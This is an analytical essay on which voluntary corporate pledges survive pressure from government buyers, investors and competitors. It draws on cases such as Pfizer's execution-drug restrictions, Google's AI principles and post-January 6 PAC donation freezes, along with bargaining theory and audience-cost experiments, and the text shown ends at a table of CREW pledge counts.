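# Which voluntary corporate commitments survive pressure from powerful customers

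## What counts as a commitment surviving

A voluntary commitment, or pledge, is a company's public promise to do or not do something when no law requires it to. Companies make such promises about matters such as carbon emissions, arms sales and the testing of AI systems, and some later face a government buyer or an investor who wants the promise dropped. The drug maker Pfizer moved in May 2016 to keep its products out of executions, as Dyer reported in *Pfizer blocks sales of its drugs for executions* (2016). Eighteen months later it was asking 31 states to return any stock they held, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Pfizer demands return of drugs set for use in US lethal injections* (2017). Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons and deleted the promise in February 2025, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025).

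A pledge survives if it still stands in its original scope, and the company still acts on it, after someone with power over the company has pressed for its removal. This definition is stricter than recording Pfizer's promise as kept and Google's as broken, which would leave out much of what matters. Pfizer could keep its word while a prison got the same drug from another supplier, and Google could delete a sentence without ever selling a weapon. A deletion also doesn't prove that a customer asked for it.

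### The forms a promise takes

*Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Protection in the European Union* (Börkey and Lévêque, 1998) sorts environmental promises by how large a part the government plays. In a unilateral commitment, firms set both the target and the rules for checking it. In a public voluntary scheme, an agency writes the standard and firms choose whether to join. In a negotiated agreement, the government and firms bargain over the terms. This classification works well for pollution, but for promises about what a customer may do with a product, it matters more who can change the wording and who can enforce it.

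A published principle is the loosest form of commitment. The company announces what it will and won't do, but usually nobody outside gains a right to enforce it. The scope of the principle still matters. In its 2018 principles, Google ruled out weapons but said it would keep working with militaries on cybersecurity, training and recruitment, so a later army contract for network defence would not have broken its promise.

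A usage policy is a seller's published rules on what its product may be used for. Customers accept it when they buy, but the seller can normally change it on its own, so a large customer can ask for a change or a private exemption.

A contract term binds both sides, and neither can change it alone. The kind that matters most here is the use restriction, which forbids the customer to use a product for a named purpose. Pfizer's version, quoted in BioSpace's *Pfizer Joins 24 Other Companies in Blocking Use of 7 Drugs*, requires government buyers to certify that they are buying the drugs for patient care and will not pass them on. A government may instead want an "any lawful use" clause, which lets it use the product for any purpose the law allows, whatever the seller's own rules.

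In a joint industry pledge, several rivals promise the same thing. Börkey and Lévêque found that such codes generally did not provide for monitoring, reporting or sanctions. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme was a partial exception, but it varied by country. In Canada, teams of two industry people and two outsiders inspected each plant. In France, the firms reported on themselves, and the codes were only recommendations. By 1998, even the Canadian industry association had never used its power to expel a member.

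Last, a time-limited moratorium is a promise to stop doing something until a date or an event. Many other pledges contain a similar limit, an escape clause that lets the company drop or suspend the pledge when a stated condition is met. The AI safety commitments that the White House obtained from seven companies in July 2023 run only until regulation on "substantially the same issues" takes effect, as Morar and Trivedi noted in *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count* (2023). A company that resumes sales the day after its moratorium expires has kept its word, even if there were good reasons to renew the moratorium.

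A company often makes the same promise in more than one form, and one form can survive when another doesn't. The company may delete a principle from its website while its contracts still include the restriction, or leave the principle up and sign a contract that makes it largely ineffective.

### Who is pressing, and with what

A powerful customer is a buyer, usually a government, that can impose losses on the seller beyond the loss of one contract. A buyer that provides 40% of a firm's revenue can put the whole firm in trouble by withdrawing all its business. A government can also cut a supplier off from other customers. In the United States, a supply chain risk designation excludes a supplier's product from defence systems on national security grounds, which affects the contractors who build those systems as well as the department that runs them. The government is often the company's regulator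 too, with the power to approve licences and mergers and to open or close investigations. A company may take these powers into account even if no official mentions them.

A buyer's ability to find another seller can increase or reduce the pressure on a commitment. A customer with alternatives can credibly threaten to leave, but it also has less reason to fight over the commitment, since it can get the same thing from another supplier (substitution). A government with no other supplier has a strong reason to fight and may also have the means.

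Investors can pressure a company by withholding capital or voting against directors, but they do not want the forbidden product itself. They want the revenue or relief from the cost, so a company can sometimes satisfy them by finding the money elsewhere, while a buyer who wants one particular use is harder to satisfy.

Competitors can put pressure on a commitment without demanding anything. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes how in February 2026 the AI company Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the company could not bind itself alone while rivals were "blazing ahead". The case shows that competition can end a commitment, but it is weak evidence about what powerful customers can extract, because no rival had asked Anthropic for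 anything. In practice the pressures mix, since a buyer's threat to leave and an investor's complaint about lost revenue both have more force when a competitor is waiting.

### Five outcomes

| Outcome | Rule |
|---|---|
| Kept | Someone with power over the company pressed for removal; the pledge stands in its original scope and the company still acts on it. |
| Narrowed | The company holds to part of the pledge but has taken out some uses, customers or products, either by rewriting it or by reading an exception into it. |
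| Suspended | The company has stopped applying the pledge for a period, or until a stated condition changes, and has not withdrawn it. |
| Dropped | The company has withdrawn the pledge, or has stopped acting on it altogether. |
| Never tested | The pledge stands, and there is no record of anyone with power over the company pressing for its removal. |

The fact-checking organisation PolitiFact set a precedent for grading promises this way when it followed 533 of Barack Obama's promises over eight years and gave each a final rating of kept, broken or compromise. PolitiFact's *The Obameter* explains that the ratings depend on outcomes, not intentions, so a promise that Congress blocked still counts as broken. Companies should be judged as strictly, so a pledge has not survived if the firm drops it, even with regret and under a threat it could hardly resist.

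PolitiFact didn't need a "never tested" rating because most of a president's promises are to do something. Many corporate pledges are promises not to do something, and a company can keep one for decades simply because nobody asks it to do otherwise.

A pledge that a company drops without any known customer demand still counts as dropped, but it is counted separately from pledges dropped under customer pressure. Every grade is dated, and "kept" means only that the company had kept the pledge as of that date.

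### Text, conduct and use

A hypothetical camera company promises never to supply face-matching software for identifying people at protests, but its largest customer, an interior ministry, wants that software. Three things need checking afterwards: whether the written promise still stands, whether the company keeps it, and whether the ministry ends up identifying protesters.

A company can keep the text of a commitment without following it, and can follow it without preventing the harm. Suppose a company has promised not to supply software for identifying protesters, and a ministry wants to buy some. The company might leave the promise on its website while its sales team supplies a reseller that everyone in the office knows is buying for the ministry, so protesters are identified despite the promise. It might instead refuse the sale and keep its promise, but protesters are still identified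 because the ministry buys equivalent software from a rival a month later. Or it might delete the promise to placate the minister, but the software is never used on protesters because its engineers quietly never build the feature and the ministry loses interest.

Survival, as defined above, depends on the first two answers. The refusing company in the second version kept its pledge, even though its refusal changed nothing for anyone at the protest. People who campaign for such pledges mostly care about the third answer, which depends on things a promise alone does not provide. One is control after sale, the seller's practical ability to see, limit or stop a use once the customer has the product. Another is distribution control, a system that limits who can buy or resell the product. Pfizer had such a system, but Outsourcing-Pharma reported that Nebraska still announced an execution in November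 2017 using types of drug that Pfizer makes, without disclosing where it got them.

Scholars of international law faced the same problem with treaties. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, distinguishes compliance, which is behaviour that conforms to a rule, from effectiveness, which is how far the rule produces the desired change in behaviour. For most of their history, the whaling treaties set total quotas at roughly what the industry wanted to catch anyway, so recorded compliance was nearly perfect but the quotas constrained almost nobody. The former Soviet states met many of their environmental obligations because their economies had collapsed. Likewise, the absence of a forbidden use doesn't prove that the pledge prevented it.

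Organisational researchers call these gaps decoupling. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* distinguishes two kinds. In a gap between policy and practice, an organisation doesn't carry out its policy, as with the camera maker and the obliging reseller. In a gap between means and ends, it carries out the policy but the policy doesn't produce the intended result. The article argues that the gap between means and ends has become the more common and more consequential.

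A company's conduct is harder to check than the text of its commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies that had signed the White House commitments, and the average company could show public evidence for just 53% of what it had promised. A zero on any item meant only that the researchers found no adequate disclosure, so the company might have done the work without reporting it. Sometimes, though, the mismatch between text and conduct is public. Gallagher reports that Elon Musk's AI company xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a particular honesty test, and a week later released one that scored 71.9%. xAI said the rule did not apply because the model was for coding. Either the rule was narrower than it looked or xAI broke it within a week.

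### What might make the difference

Five features are plausible predictors of survival. They are hypotheses at this stage:

- Specific wording: a company has less room to reinterpret a precise prohibition than a general value.
- Public attention: employees, consumers and others who see a company break its word can make it pay, a loss known as an audience cost.
- Cost: a pledge is easier to keep when keeping it forgoes little revenue.
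- Control after sale: a company that can see and stop a forbidden use can enforce its pledge without relying on the customer's good faith.
- Whether rivals join: if every seller refuses, the customer has no substitute and no single seller loses ground by refusing.

### Why the famous cases mislead

A pledge that requires no sacrifice will survive whether or not the company would resist pressure. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) illustrates the problem with a school board member who supports cutting music budgets. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals are down by 75%, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She counts about as few wrong notes in each and concludes that rehearsals are useless, but her own orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. States choose treaties in much the same way,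 and companies surely choose pledges that way too. A long record of kept promises may therefore reflect either strong resolve or easy promises. An untested pledge is no evidence of resistance to pressure, because the two explanations can't be distinguished until someone with power asks for what the pledge forbids.

Studying only pledges that faced a test can still mislead, because people remember the dramatic cases. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, describes scholars who studied a handful of fast-growing economies, such as South Korea, Taiwan and Brazil. They noticed that all of them repressed organised labour, and concluded that repression helped growth. When Geddes scored a much wider set of developing countries, slow growers repressed labour just as often. The level of repression accounted for about 7% of the variation in growth, and the relationship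 ran very slightly in the opposite direction to the one the scholars had claimed. Similarly, someone who studies only celebrated refusals and finds staff protests behind every one can't conclude that protests help commitments survive, because there may have been just as many protests at the companies that gave in.

The customers' own choices distort the record further. Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, examined a dispute over how often threats deter an attack once a crisis has begun. One pair of researchers counted 34 successes in 58 crises, while another pair found at most two in largely the same history. Fearon's explanation is that challengers choose which threats to test. A state that challenges a defender it believes to be serious must badly want what is at stake, so the most credible threats face the most determined opponents and often fail.

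Counting only the pledges that customers challenge could make firm wording look less effective than it is. In an invented example, twenty pledges are firmly worded and twenty are vague. Half of each group faces customers who badly want the forbidden use, and the other half faces customers who would merely like it. The lukewarm customers don't challenge the firm pledges, so all ten stand. The determined customers do, and four of ten hold. Both kinds of customer challenge the vague pledges, of which seven of ten hold against lukewarm customers and two of ten against determined ones. Among challenged pledges, four in ten firm ones survive, compared with nine in twenty vague ones, so vague wording looks slightly better. But across all pledges, fourteen of the twenty firm ones survive, compared with nine of the twenty vague ones. The record of challenges omits the ten firm pledges whose wording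 deterred lukewarm customers from asking, which is where firm wording made the most difference.

Some pledges disappear without any confrontation. The Finnish airline Finnair had an emissions target for 2020. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) found that when 2020 came, Finnair's financial statements did not mention that target and offered new ones for 2025 and 2045. This is common. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) traced 1,041 firms with targets that ended in 2020. Of these, 633 met the target, 88 missed it, and 320 never disclosed an outcome. Some of those 320 had moved on to more ambitious goals, so not all of them were hiding a failure. But where the researchers could work out the result from the firm's own emissions data, 63% would have missed.

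Jiang and colleagues found no press coverage of any of the 320 cases in which a company's emissions target disappeared. Reporters covered three of the 88 outright failures, and all three companies had already admitted the failure in their own reports. A list of broken climate pledges compiled from newspapers would therefore have included only those three companies. Refusals to sell may well get more attention than missed emissions targets, because a government that wants a weapon can complain publicly. But when a seller quietly grants a customer an exemption, neither has a reason to publicise it.

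Changes of wording can at least be traced if someone keeps the old version. Bloomberg's reporters identified what Google had removed from its AI principles by comparing the page with earlier screenshots (Love, Solon and Alba, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, 2025). Since November 2025, Open Terms Archive, a project that records changes to online terms, has checked the published terms of twelve generative AI services twice a day. For earlier years, the record depends on which copies people happened to save, and none of these sources covers private contracts.

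## Theory and experiments on when a company keeps a costly promise

No law obliges a company to keep a pledge, so a company that keeps a costly one must have another reason. Thomas Hobbes thought people keep their word only out of fear of the consequences of breaking it or pride in being seen to keep it. He considered pride too rare to count on, especially among people who pursue wealth or power. In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, the economist Williamson (1985) quotes Hobbes on this but rejects his conclusion that only a coercive power can make people perform their agreements. Williamson argues that businesses design many of their own penalties and settle many disputes without a court.

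Most of the theory relevant to corporate pledges is about keeping promises out of fear, and in particular about how someone can arrange to be worse off if they break one.

### Binding oneself

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagines a man buying a house that is worth $20,000 to him. The seller knows this and could hold out for nearly that much. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him. The buyer has improved his position by giving up some of his own freedom, because the seller must now take $16,000 or keep the house.

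A company may be able to resist pressure from a customer by publishing a pledge. If breaking the pledge would cost the company more than the customer can offer or threaten, the customer gains nothing by asking it to. But Schelling says this tactic works only under several conditions, which corporate pledges often don't meet.

The bet only works if nobody can cancel it. The seller might offer the third person a small sum to release the buyer, pointing out that otherwise the house will sell for $16,000 and the bet will pay nothing. In Schelling's account, a contractual commitment mostly moves the negotiation to whoever can grant the release. This seriously weakens a use restriction, because the company and the customer are usually the only parties to it. If they both sign an amendment, the people it protected have no standing to object. Schelling's remedy is to bet with so many people that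 bringing them all into the negotiation becomes too expensive. A public promise to thousands of employees and users is closer to such a bet than a contract clause is.

A company that stakes its reputation on a promise also needs outsiders to know what it promised and what it finally did. Schelling notes that a negotiator with no public of its own may insist on secrecy to keep the other side's public from following the talks. A defence ministry with a classified contract is well placed to do that.

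Wording also affects whether a commitment holds. Schelling describes how one side can undo the other's commitment by confusing it. If management can show that "productivity" has several meanings, union members can no longer tell whether their leaders held to their demand about it. The same confusion gives an excuse to a negotiator who has already decided to give in. So a company and its customer can both come to favour a vague pledge, because it lets the company concede without appearing to. A more exact number doesn't help much, though. Schelling doubts that anyone could convincingly refuse to move from a wage of $2.07½ when $2.02¼ is so near. A flat rule, such as no sales to prisons for executions, avoids this problem because there is no nearby value to concede to.

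Schelling also argues that a limited agenda can protect a negotiator from threats. A trade negotiator whose instructions cover only cheese and cars can refuse to hear threats about other tariffs. A company rarely has that protection against a government, which can bring a licence or a merger approval into a dispute that began over a usage policy.

Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways a state can convince others that it means what it says. It can tie its hands, so that it incurs an audience cost later if it fails to follow through, or it can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, which is expensive immediately. A company ties its hands when it makes a public promise and sinks costs when it spends $50 million on a safety laboratory. The laboratory is some evidence that the company cares about safety, but the money is gone whether or not the company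 keeps its pledge, so the spending does little to stop it from giving in to a customer.

The distinction is less clear in practice. The political scientist Slantchev points out that military moves often do both, and some corporate spending does too. A drug maker that pays for a system to track its buyers can't recover the money, but the system then makes it cheap to turn away a forbidden buyer. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, by Quek, adds instalment costs, which the sender pays over time, and reducible costs, which the sender pays at the start and can later recover in part. In Quek's experiments, all four types made a signal more believable when the costs were high, and reducible costs did so even when they were low. The nearest corporate equivalent to a reducible cost would be a deposit that the company gets back for good behaviour.

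Williamson calls a deposit that a company forfeits if it breaks a promise a hostage, and he expects businesses to use hostages because both sides can profit. Suppose a supplier can make a part on general equipment, at a running cost of v₁, or on equipment built for one buyer, at a lower running cost of v₂ plus an outlay of k that it can't recover. The part's value to the buyer is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and production makes sense only if that value exceeds the running cost. The expected gain is then (1 − v₁)²/2 on general equipment and (1 − v₂)²/2 − k on special equipment. With v₁ = 0.6, v₂ = 0.2 and k = 0.1, these come to 0.08 and 0.22. Despite the larger gain, a supplier that distrusts the buyer won't build the special equipment, because a cancelled order would leave it with the loss. A buyer that posts a hostage it would forfeit by cancelling can get the special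 equipment built and pay a lower price.

Franchising is a plainer example. A franchiser may make its franchisees rent their sites from it on short leases, so that a franchisee who lets quality slip can lose the site and the money spent on it. Williamson argues that franchisees would want such a rule even if they ran the system themselves, because one bad outlet damages the rest. Rival companies that sign a joint pledge could post hostages to one another for the same reason. They seldom do, as the chemical industry's codes show, and the public, which most pledges are supposed to benefit, normally holds no hostage.

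Williamson also draws an argument about wording from the bicycle maker Schwinn. In 1951 Schwinn forbade its dealers to resell to unauthorised shops, and it enforced the ban for a decade while its share of the US market fell from 22% to 13%. Williamson suggests that a simple ban is easier to police than a system with exceptions, because dealers have fewer excuses for the company to check. He does not think this was Schwinn's main reason for the ban, but the argument applies well to use restrictions, where every permitted exception gives the customer another way to explain what an inspector finds.

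### Depending on a customer

How much a company loses by refusing a customer's demand depends on how much it needs that customer. In *The External Control of Organizations*, Pfeffer and Salancik (1978) argue that organisations are driven less by their managers' preferences than by whoever controls the resources they need. A resource is critical if the organisation couldn't keep functioning without it, whatever its share of the budget. A firm might survive losing a tenth of its revenue but close within weeks of losing one permit.

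Nienhüser (2008), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, traces the theory's idea of power to the sociologist Richard Emerson. One party depends on another more when it badly wants something the other controls, and less when it can get the same thing elsewhere. This applies to customers too, so a government with no substitute supplier depends on the company even while the company depends on the government for sales.

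Pfeffer and Salancik report two studies of dependence on government. In one, Israeli managers whose firms sold more to the government said they would give up more return to invest in a development area that the government had created. In the other, US defence contractors that relied more heavily on government business gave more positive replies to women who asked about jobs, at a time when the government wanted contractors to comply with affirmative action law. Both results are correlations, and firms that were already inclined to please officials may have sought out government work. The Israeli study also recorded only what managers said they would do. The contractor study measured behaviour, and it suggests that a dependent supplier does more of what the buyer wants, which may be better or worse than what it would have done alone.

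Nienhüser summarises Pfeffer and Salancik's argument that compliant firms attract more demands, because others treat a past success at influencing a firm as a sign that the next attempt will succeed too. A firm can instead create the impression that it has already met the demand, look for alternative customers, or try to gain some control over the people pressing it. Nienhüser's main complaint is that the theory lists these responses without deriving when a firm will comply and when it will resist.

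### A model of one demand

A rough answer for a single demand is that the company keeps its pledge if

**p × s × A + L > M + q × T**

The left side is what the company expects to lose by breaking the pledge. A is the audience cost if everyone who matters sees a breach and agrees that it is one. The company expects to bear only part of A, because the breach comes to light with probability p, and only a share s of the audience will then accept that it was a breach. L is any legal penalty. The right side is what the company expects to lose by refusing the customer. M is the profit it gives up, T is the damage if the customer carries out a threat, and q is the probability that the customer does so.

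In an invented example, A = $300 million, L = $0, M = $40 million, T = $200 million and q = 0.5. Refusing costs $40 million + (0.5 × $200 million) = $140 million.

| Pledge | p | s | T | Cost of breaking | Cost of refusing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific and watched | 0.9 | 0.9 | 200 | 243 | 140 | Holds |
| Specific, poorly watched | 0.3 | 0.9 | 200 | 81 | 140 | Falls |
| Vague, closely watched | 0.9 | 0.3 | 200 | 81 | 140 | Falls |
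| Vague and poorly watched | 0.3 | 0.3 | 200 | 27 | 140 | Falls |
| Specific and watched, larger threat | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1,000 | 243 | 540 | Falls |
| Vague and poorly watched, larger threat | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1,000 | 27 | 540 | Falls |

Because p and s multiply, clear wording and monitoring each do little to protect a pledge without the other. The company would break the vague, poorly monitored pledge even without a threat, since breaking it costs 27 and the sale is worth 40. It would keep the specific, monitored pledge until T passes about 406.

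If the threat is large enough, better drafting and monitoring can't make the company keep its pledge. With T at 1,000, breaking the pledge would cost only 300 even with perfect wording and perfect detection, while refusing the customer would cost 540. The specific pledge would need a legal penalty of about 297 to survive. A government can make a threat this large by threatening to cut a supplier off from other customers, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic in 2026.

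The chance q that the customer carries out its threat deserves as much attention as the size of the threat. Schelling observes that someone who threatens mutual harm often has no reason to carry it out once the threat has failed. A government that relies on a product would hurt itself by banning it, so q is lower. But officials can also bind themselves by announcing a deadline in public, since letting it pass would be embarrassing. If the company has also staked its reputation, the two may end up in a fight that neither wanted.

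In the model, rivals matter mainly through their effect on q, because a customer can easily carry out a threat to leave if rivals will supply the use the company forbids, but the threat is empty if they all refuse.

### What the model leaves out

The formula leaves out Hobbes's second motive, pride. Some founders would turn down a great deal of money before they broke a particular promise, so for them the left side needs another term. Pfeffer and Salancik, however, cite research in which changes of leader explained little of the variation in what organisations did compared with changes in circumstances. They also argue that powerful outsiders influence who gets the top jobs. A founder's conviction may therefore protect a pledge only while the founder stays in charge, and a powerful customer or investor may influence how long that is.

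The model also covers only one demand, while most companies expect more. Suppose conceding would invite two further demands at a cost of $60 million each. Keeping the vague, poorly watched pledge is then worth $27 million + $120 million = $147 million, slightly more than the $140 million cost of refusing, so the company has reason to hold firm even though the public would hardly notice a breach. Schelling's negotiators use this argument openly when they say that if they did it for one customer, they would have to do it for everyone. The argument is strongest for a company with many customers who might ask, but a company with a single dominant buyer can still worry about that buyer's next request.

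The model's largest simplification is its treatment of employees. It treats the audience as one body with one chance of noticing, but the engineers who build a secret exemption know about it at once. For example, $200 million of the $300 million might come from consumers and other outsiders, and $100 million from staff who might leave. If outsiders have a 10% chance of finding out and staff a 90% chance, and nine in ten of each group would call the exemption a breach, the expected cost is $18 million + $81 million = $99 million. With a 10% chance for everyone, it would be $27 million. The higher figure is still too low to outweigh the threat in the example, but it outweighs the $40 million sale. If the firm can't replace a few of the people who leave, they are a critical resource in Pfeffer and Salancik's sense, and the dollar figure understates the loss.

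### Who punishes a broken promise

Researchers have studied A and s more directly than the other terms, starting with work on presidents. Audience costs are hard to measure from historical cases, because a leader who expects a heavy penalty for backing down will avoid making the threat. *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) therefore used survey experiments. Respondents read about a foreign crisis in which the president stayed out, either after threatening force or without having threatened it. Audience costs appeared across a wide range of conditions. When asked why they disapproved of a president who backed down, 72% of respondents cited his saying one thing and doing another.

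Tomz tested threats to act, but most corporate pledges are promises to refrain. In *Backing Out or Backing In?*, Levy, McKoy and colleagues tested both. They randomly assigned 2,226 people to six groups of about 370, and all of them read that one country had invaded another. In some groups the president had threatened to send troops, and in others he had promised to stay out. He then either kept his word or reversed it. This design allows a comparison of presidents who did the same thing, such as sending troops, after saying different things.

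Respondents punished both reversals, but they punished a dropped threat more than a broken promise to stay out. Levy and colleagues also told some groups that the president had changed course because of new information. This excuse helped him in both cases, but it helped more when he had dropped a threat, where he even gained support. A company that breaks a pledge may therefore face a smaller penalty than the early work on threats suggests, but saying that circumstances have changed may also be a weaker defence.

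These findings may not transfer to companies. As Levy and colleagues describe Tomz's results, most people who disapproved were worried about their country's reputation for resolve, and only a minority objected to the dishonesty itself. Voters share in their country's reputation. Shoppers have no similar stake in whether a software company keeps its word, though its employees and shareholders do.

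Audiences also seem more divided over inconsistent companies than over inconsistent political leaders. Evers, Fisher and Schaaf note in *Is There a Trump Effect?* that earlier studies consistently found disapproval of inconsistent leaders across party lines. Tyler Milfeld, Courtney Peters and Jennifer Tatara ran three experiments on brands that faced a backlash after taking a public stance, which the Advertising Research Foundation summarises in *Fueling or Suppressing Brand Activism Backlash* (2025). They compared four responses: retracting the stance, acknowledging the controversy without withdrawing, reaffirming the stance, and saying nothing. Supporters of the stance thought the brand most hypocritical, and liked it least, when it retracted. Opponents cared much less which response the company chose.

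In DePaul University's interview *The high cost of retraction in brand activism*, Tatara added that retraction doesn't win opponents over, and that silence did about as well as reaffirming the stance. A company under pressure to drop a pledge might therefore choose to say nothing, but that works only while it keeps the pledge, since the silent companies in the experiments had not reversed anything.

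Retractions did less damage when the company gave a reason such as the safety of its employees. Supporters then saw the company as less hypocritical, although Tatara cautions that goodwill didn't necessarily return. A company that yields to a government will often have a serious-sounding reason to offer, most obviously national security. None of these experiments tested that excuse, but if it works the same way, it lowers s just when the pressure is greatest.

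Other experiments study misconduct by companies known for good works, a looser kind of inconsistency than a broken pledge. The Institute for Public Relations' *The Joint Effect of Corporate Social Irresponsibility and Social Responsibility* describes two, with 361 and 291 US adults, in which participants reacted more harshly when the misconduct was in the same area as the company's earlier good works. *Corporate Social Irresponsibility and Corporate Hypocrisy* (2020) reports the same pattern for perceived hypocrisy. Breaking a specific pledge is by definition misconduct in the area where the company claimed virtue, so the company should expect the harsher reaction. A company that claimed only to be responsible in general can more easily present its misconduct as unrelated.

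Who reveals the breach also matters. In three experiments by Grappi et al. (2024), consumers thought worse of a company that apologised after a campaigning organisation exposed its wrongdoing, because the apology seemed hypocritical. So outside monitors may make a breach more damaging to the company as well as more likely to be detected.

Neither set of experiments shows whether a company will keep a costly promise. In *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, Trager and Vavreck (2011) object that early work on presidents showed that backing down lowers a president's approval but didn't compare that loss with the damage from going to war. Two large survey experiments filled this gap by measuring approval at every outcome of a crisis, including war. The corporate experiments still have the same gap, because they measure how consumers react to a broken promise but not what the company would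 have suffered by keeping it.

### From stated intentions to lost sales

Most of the corporate studies also measure only what people say. *What to say and what to do* (2020), for example, randomly assigned 548 US consumers to one of six descriptions of a company, with or without a stated mission and with different accounts of its sustainability work, and then asked about their trust in it and whether they would switch brands. It is easy to say yes, but actually switching may be more expensive or less convenient, and customers have to do it weeks later in a shop, when they may have forgotten the matter or have no decent alternative. The experimenter has also just told participants about the inconsistency, so p is 1, whereas most real customers never hear about most breaches.

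Some people may announce a boycott mainly for others to see. Hou and Poliquin tested this by showing participants a chief executive who advocated gun rights and telling some that their response would be private and others that it would be public. According to an account in UCLA Anderson Review, the two groups did not differ measurably, as they should have if display were the main motive. This suggests boycotts are more sincere than cynics suppose, although people who sincerely choose to boycott in an experiment can still lose their resolve before their next purchase.

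Some of the anger does seem to reduce sales. *Corporate Social Hypocrisy and Firm Sales* (2019) combined two experiments with ten years of data on 3,308 firms and found that consumers bought less from firms that claimed to be responsible when they were not. Research summarised by the Becker Friedman Institute found that consumers' responses to companies' social stances were financially meaningful and, though they faded, still detectable a year later. Whether a stance helped or hurt revenue depended mainly on who the company's existing customers were.

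In the best-known recent case, the retailer Target lost 10% of its store traffic after it retreated from its diversity programmes, according to the Strategic Management Society's *For Big Brands, There's No Such Thing as Neutral*. The retreat may not explain the whole drop, since store traffic can fall for many reasons. The article also describes a consumer backlash against Harley-Davidson, Ford and others after an activist publicised their diversity programmes. For a divisive pledge, A therefore has to be a net figure, because some customers will punish the company for keeping its word.

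Target's angry customers could shop elsewhere, but a company that sells mainly to defence ministries has few consumers to lose. Its own staff are best placed to punish it for breaking a pledge, and none of these experiments sampled such staff.

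## Counts of kept and broken pledges across many companies

Only the records of real companies show how often companies break promises, though experiments can measure how angry people get when a promise is broken. Researchers and campaign groups have compiled four large sets of such records, on political donations, carbon emissions, AI safety and diversity programmes. The donation records are the most useful because US law requires public reports of these donations, so outsiders can check whether a company kept its word, and because powerful politicians plainly wanted the donations to resume.

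### Political donations after the Capitol attack

On 6 January 2021, supporters of Donald Trump stormed the US Capitol to try to overturn his election defeat. The same day, 147 Republican legislators voted against certifying the result. Many large companies had supported these objectors through political action committees (PACs). A corporate PAC collects voluntary donations from employees, while the company pays the running costs and decides which politicians get the money. Within days, companies began promising to stop their PACs from giving to the objectors.

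Li and DiSalvo (2022), in *Can Stakeholders Mobilize Businesses for the Protection of Democracy?*, followed 280 Fortune 500 companies that had previously given to objectors and that CNN had asked about their plans. Thirty-six promised to stop giving to the objectors specifically, and 87 announced a pause in all federal giving while they reconsidered whom to support. Of the rest, 147 did not reply and ten said they would change nothing.

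The targeted freezes lasted much longer than the general pauses. Nearly all the companies with a targeted freeze gave objectors nothing through the third quarter of 2021. Li and DiSalvo found in a later update that companies with a general pause held back for one quarter, and by the second were as likely to fund objectors as companies that had promised nothing. The targeted freezes weakened in 2022, when significantly more of the companies that had made them gave to at least one objector. Even then, these companies gave less often than the others, and most supported far fewer objectors.

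Freezes aimed at named people were more specific than general pauses, but part of the gap between them reflects how much the companies promised, not how firmly they held to it. Most of the general pauses ran only from January to March 2021, a slow period for donations, according to Good Authority's *Are U.S. companies punishing Republicans for Jan. 6?* A company that paused for those months and started donating again in April kept its word.

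Workforce politics is a more serious problem for the comparison. Li and DiSalvo estimated how Democratic each company's supporters were from three measures: the PAC's past donations, employees' personal donations, and whether the company's Twitter followers also followed the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren or the Republican senator Ted Cruz. By every measure, companies whose supporters were more Democratic were more likely to choose a targeted freeze, but only the PAC's past donations predicted a general pause.

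So the companies that chose the specific wording were also the ones whose staff would have been angriest if donations resumed. Those staff can often find out where the PAC's money goes, and they can stop contributing to the PAC. They might have held their employers to a vaguer promise just as well. A fair test of the wording would compare companies that had similar workforces but made different promises, and a comparison of companies that chose their own wording can't do that. It is also unclear whether employees were the group that mattered, because only the Twitter measure remained individually significant when Li and DiSalvo put all three measures into one model. Executives' personal donations also predicted targeted freezes, which suggests that some executives made the pledge sincerely.

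Individual cases show more directly how wording can let a company back out of a pledge. The insurer Cigna said it would stop supporting officials who had "hindered a peaceful transition of power". Three months later it argued that it could fund objectors because votes in Congress are "by definition, part of the peaceful transition of power". Popular Information's *Five years later, these 10 corporations still aren't funding election deniers* (2026) compares this with the pledge of the media company Comcast, which named the people who had voted against certification and so ruled out that argument. Comcast still broke its pledge, which had promised to "suspend" donations without saying for how long.

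Other companies kept to the letter of their pledges by giving through intermediaries. The Hill's *Few companies stick with pledge to shut off funding for GOP objectors* (2021) reported that Comcast gave $15,000 to each of two Republican campaign committees, and that AT&T gave $5,000 to a fund affiliated with an objector. Neither had donated directly to an objector's campaign. Li and DiSalvo found no systematic evasion of this kind among the targeted freezes. They checked objectors' own fundraising committees, bundled donations from employees, and gifts to an association of Republican attorneys general, but not the party campaign committees that Comcast used.

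### How the donation pledges wore away

Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a watchdog group, tracked a broader set of pledges for more than four years. It included smaller companies and industry groups, and counted promises to "re-evaluate" donations as well as promises to stop them. The figures below come from three CREW sources: its two-year count, *Corporations have given over $100 million to the Sedition Caucus* (2024), and *Corporate America has largely abandoned its post-January 6 promises on democracy*. The percentages and the number still holding back after one year are calculated from those figures.

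| Date of count | Pledges tracked | Still not giving | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | 231 | 101 | 44% |
| January 2023 | 231 | 65 | 28% |
| August 2024 | 249 | 37 | 15% |
| 2025 | nearly 250 | 15 | 6% |

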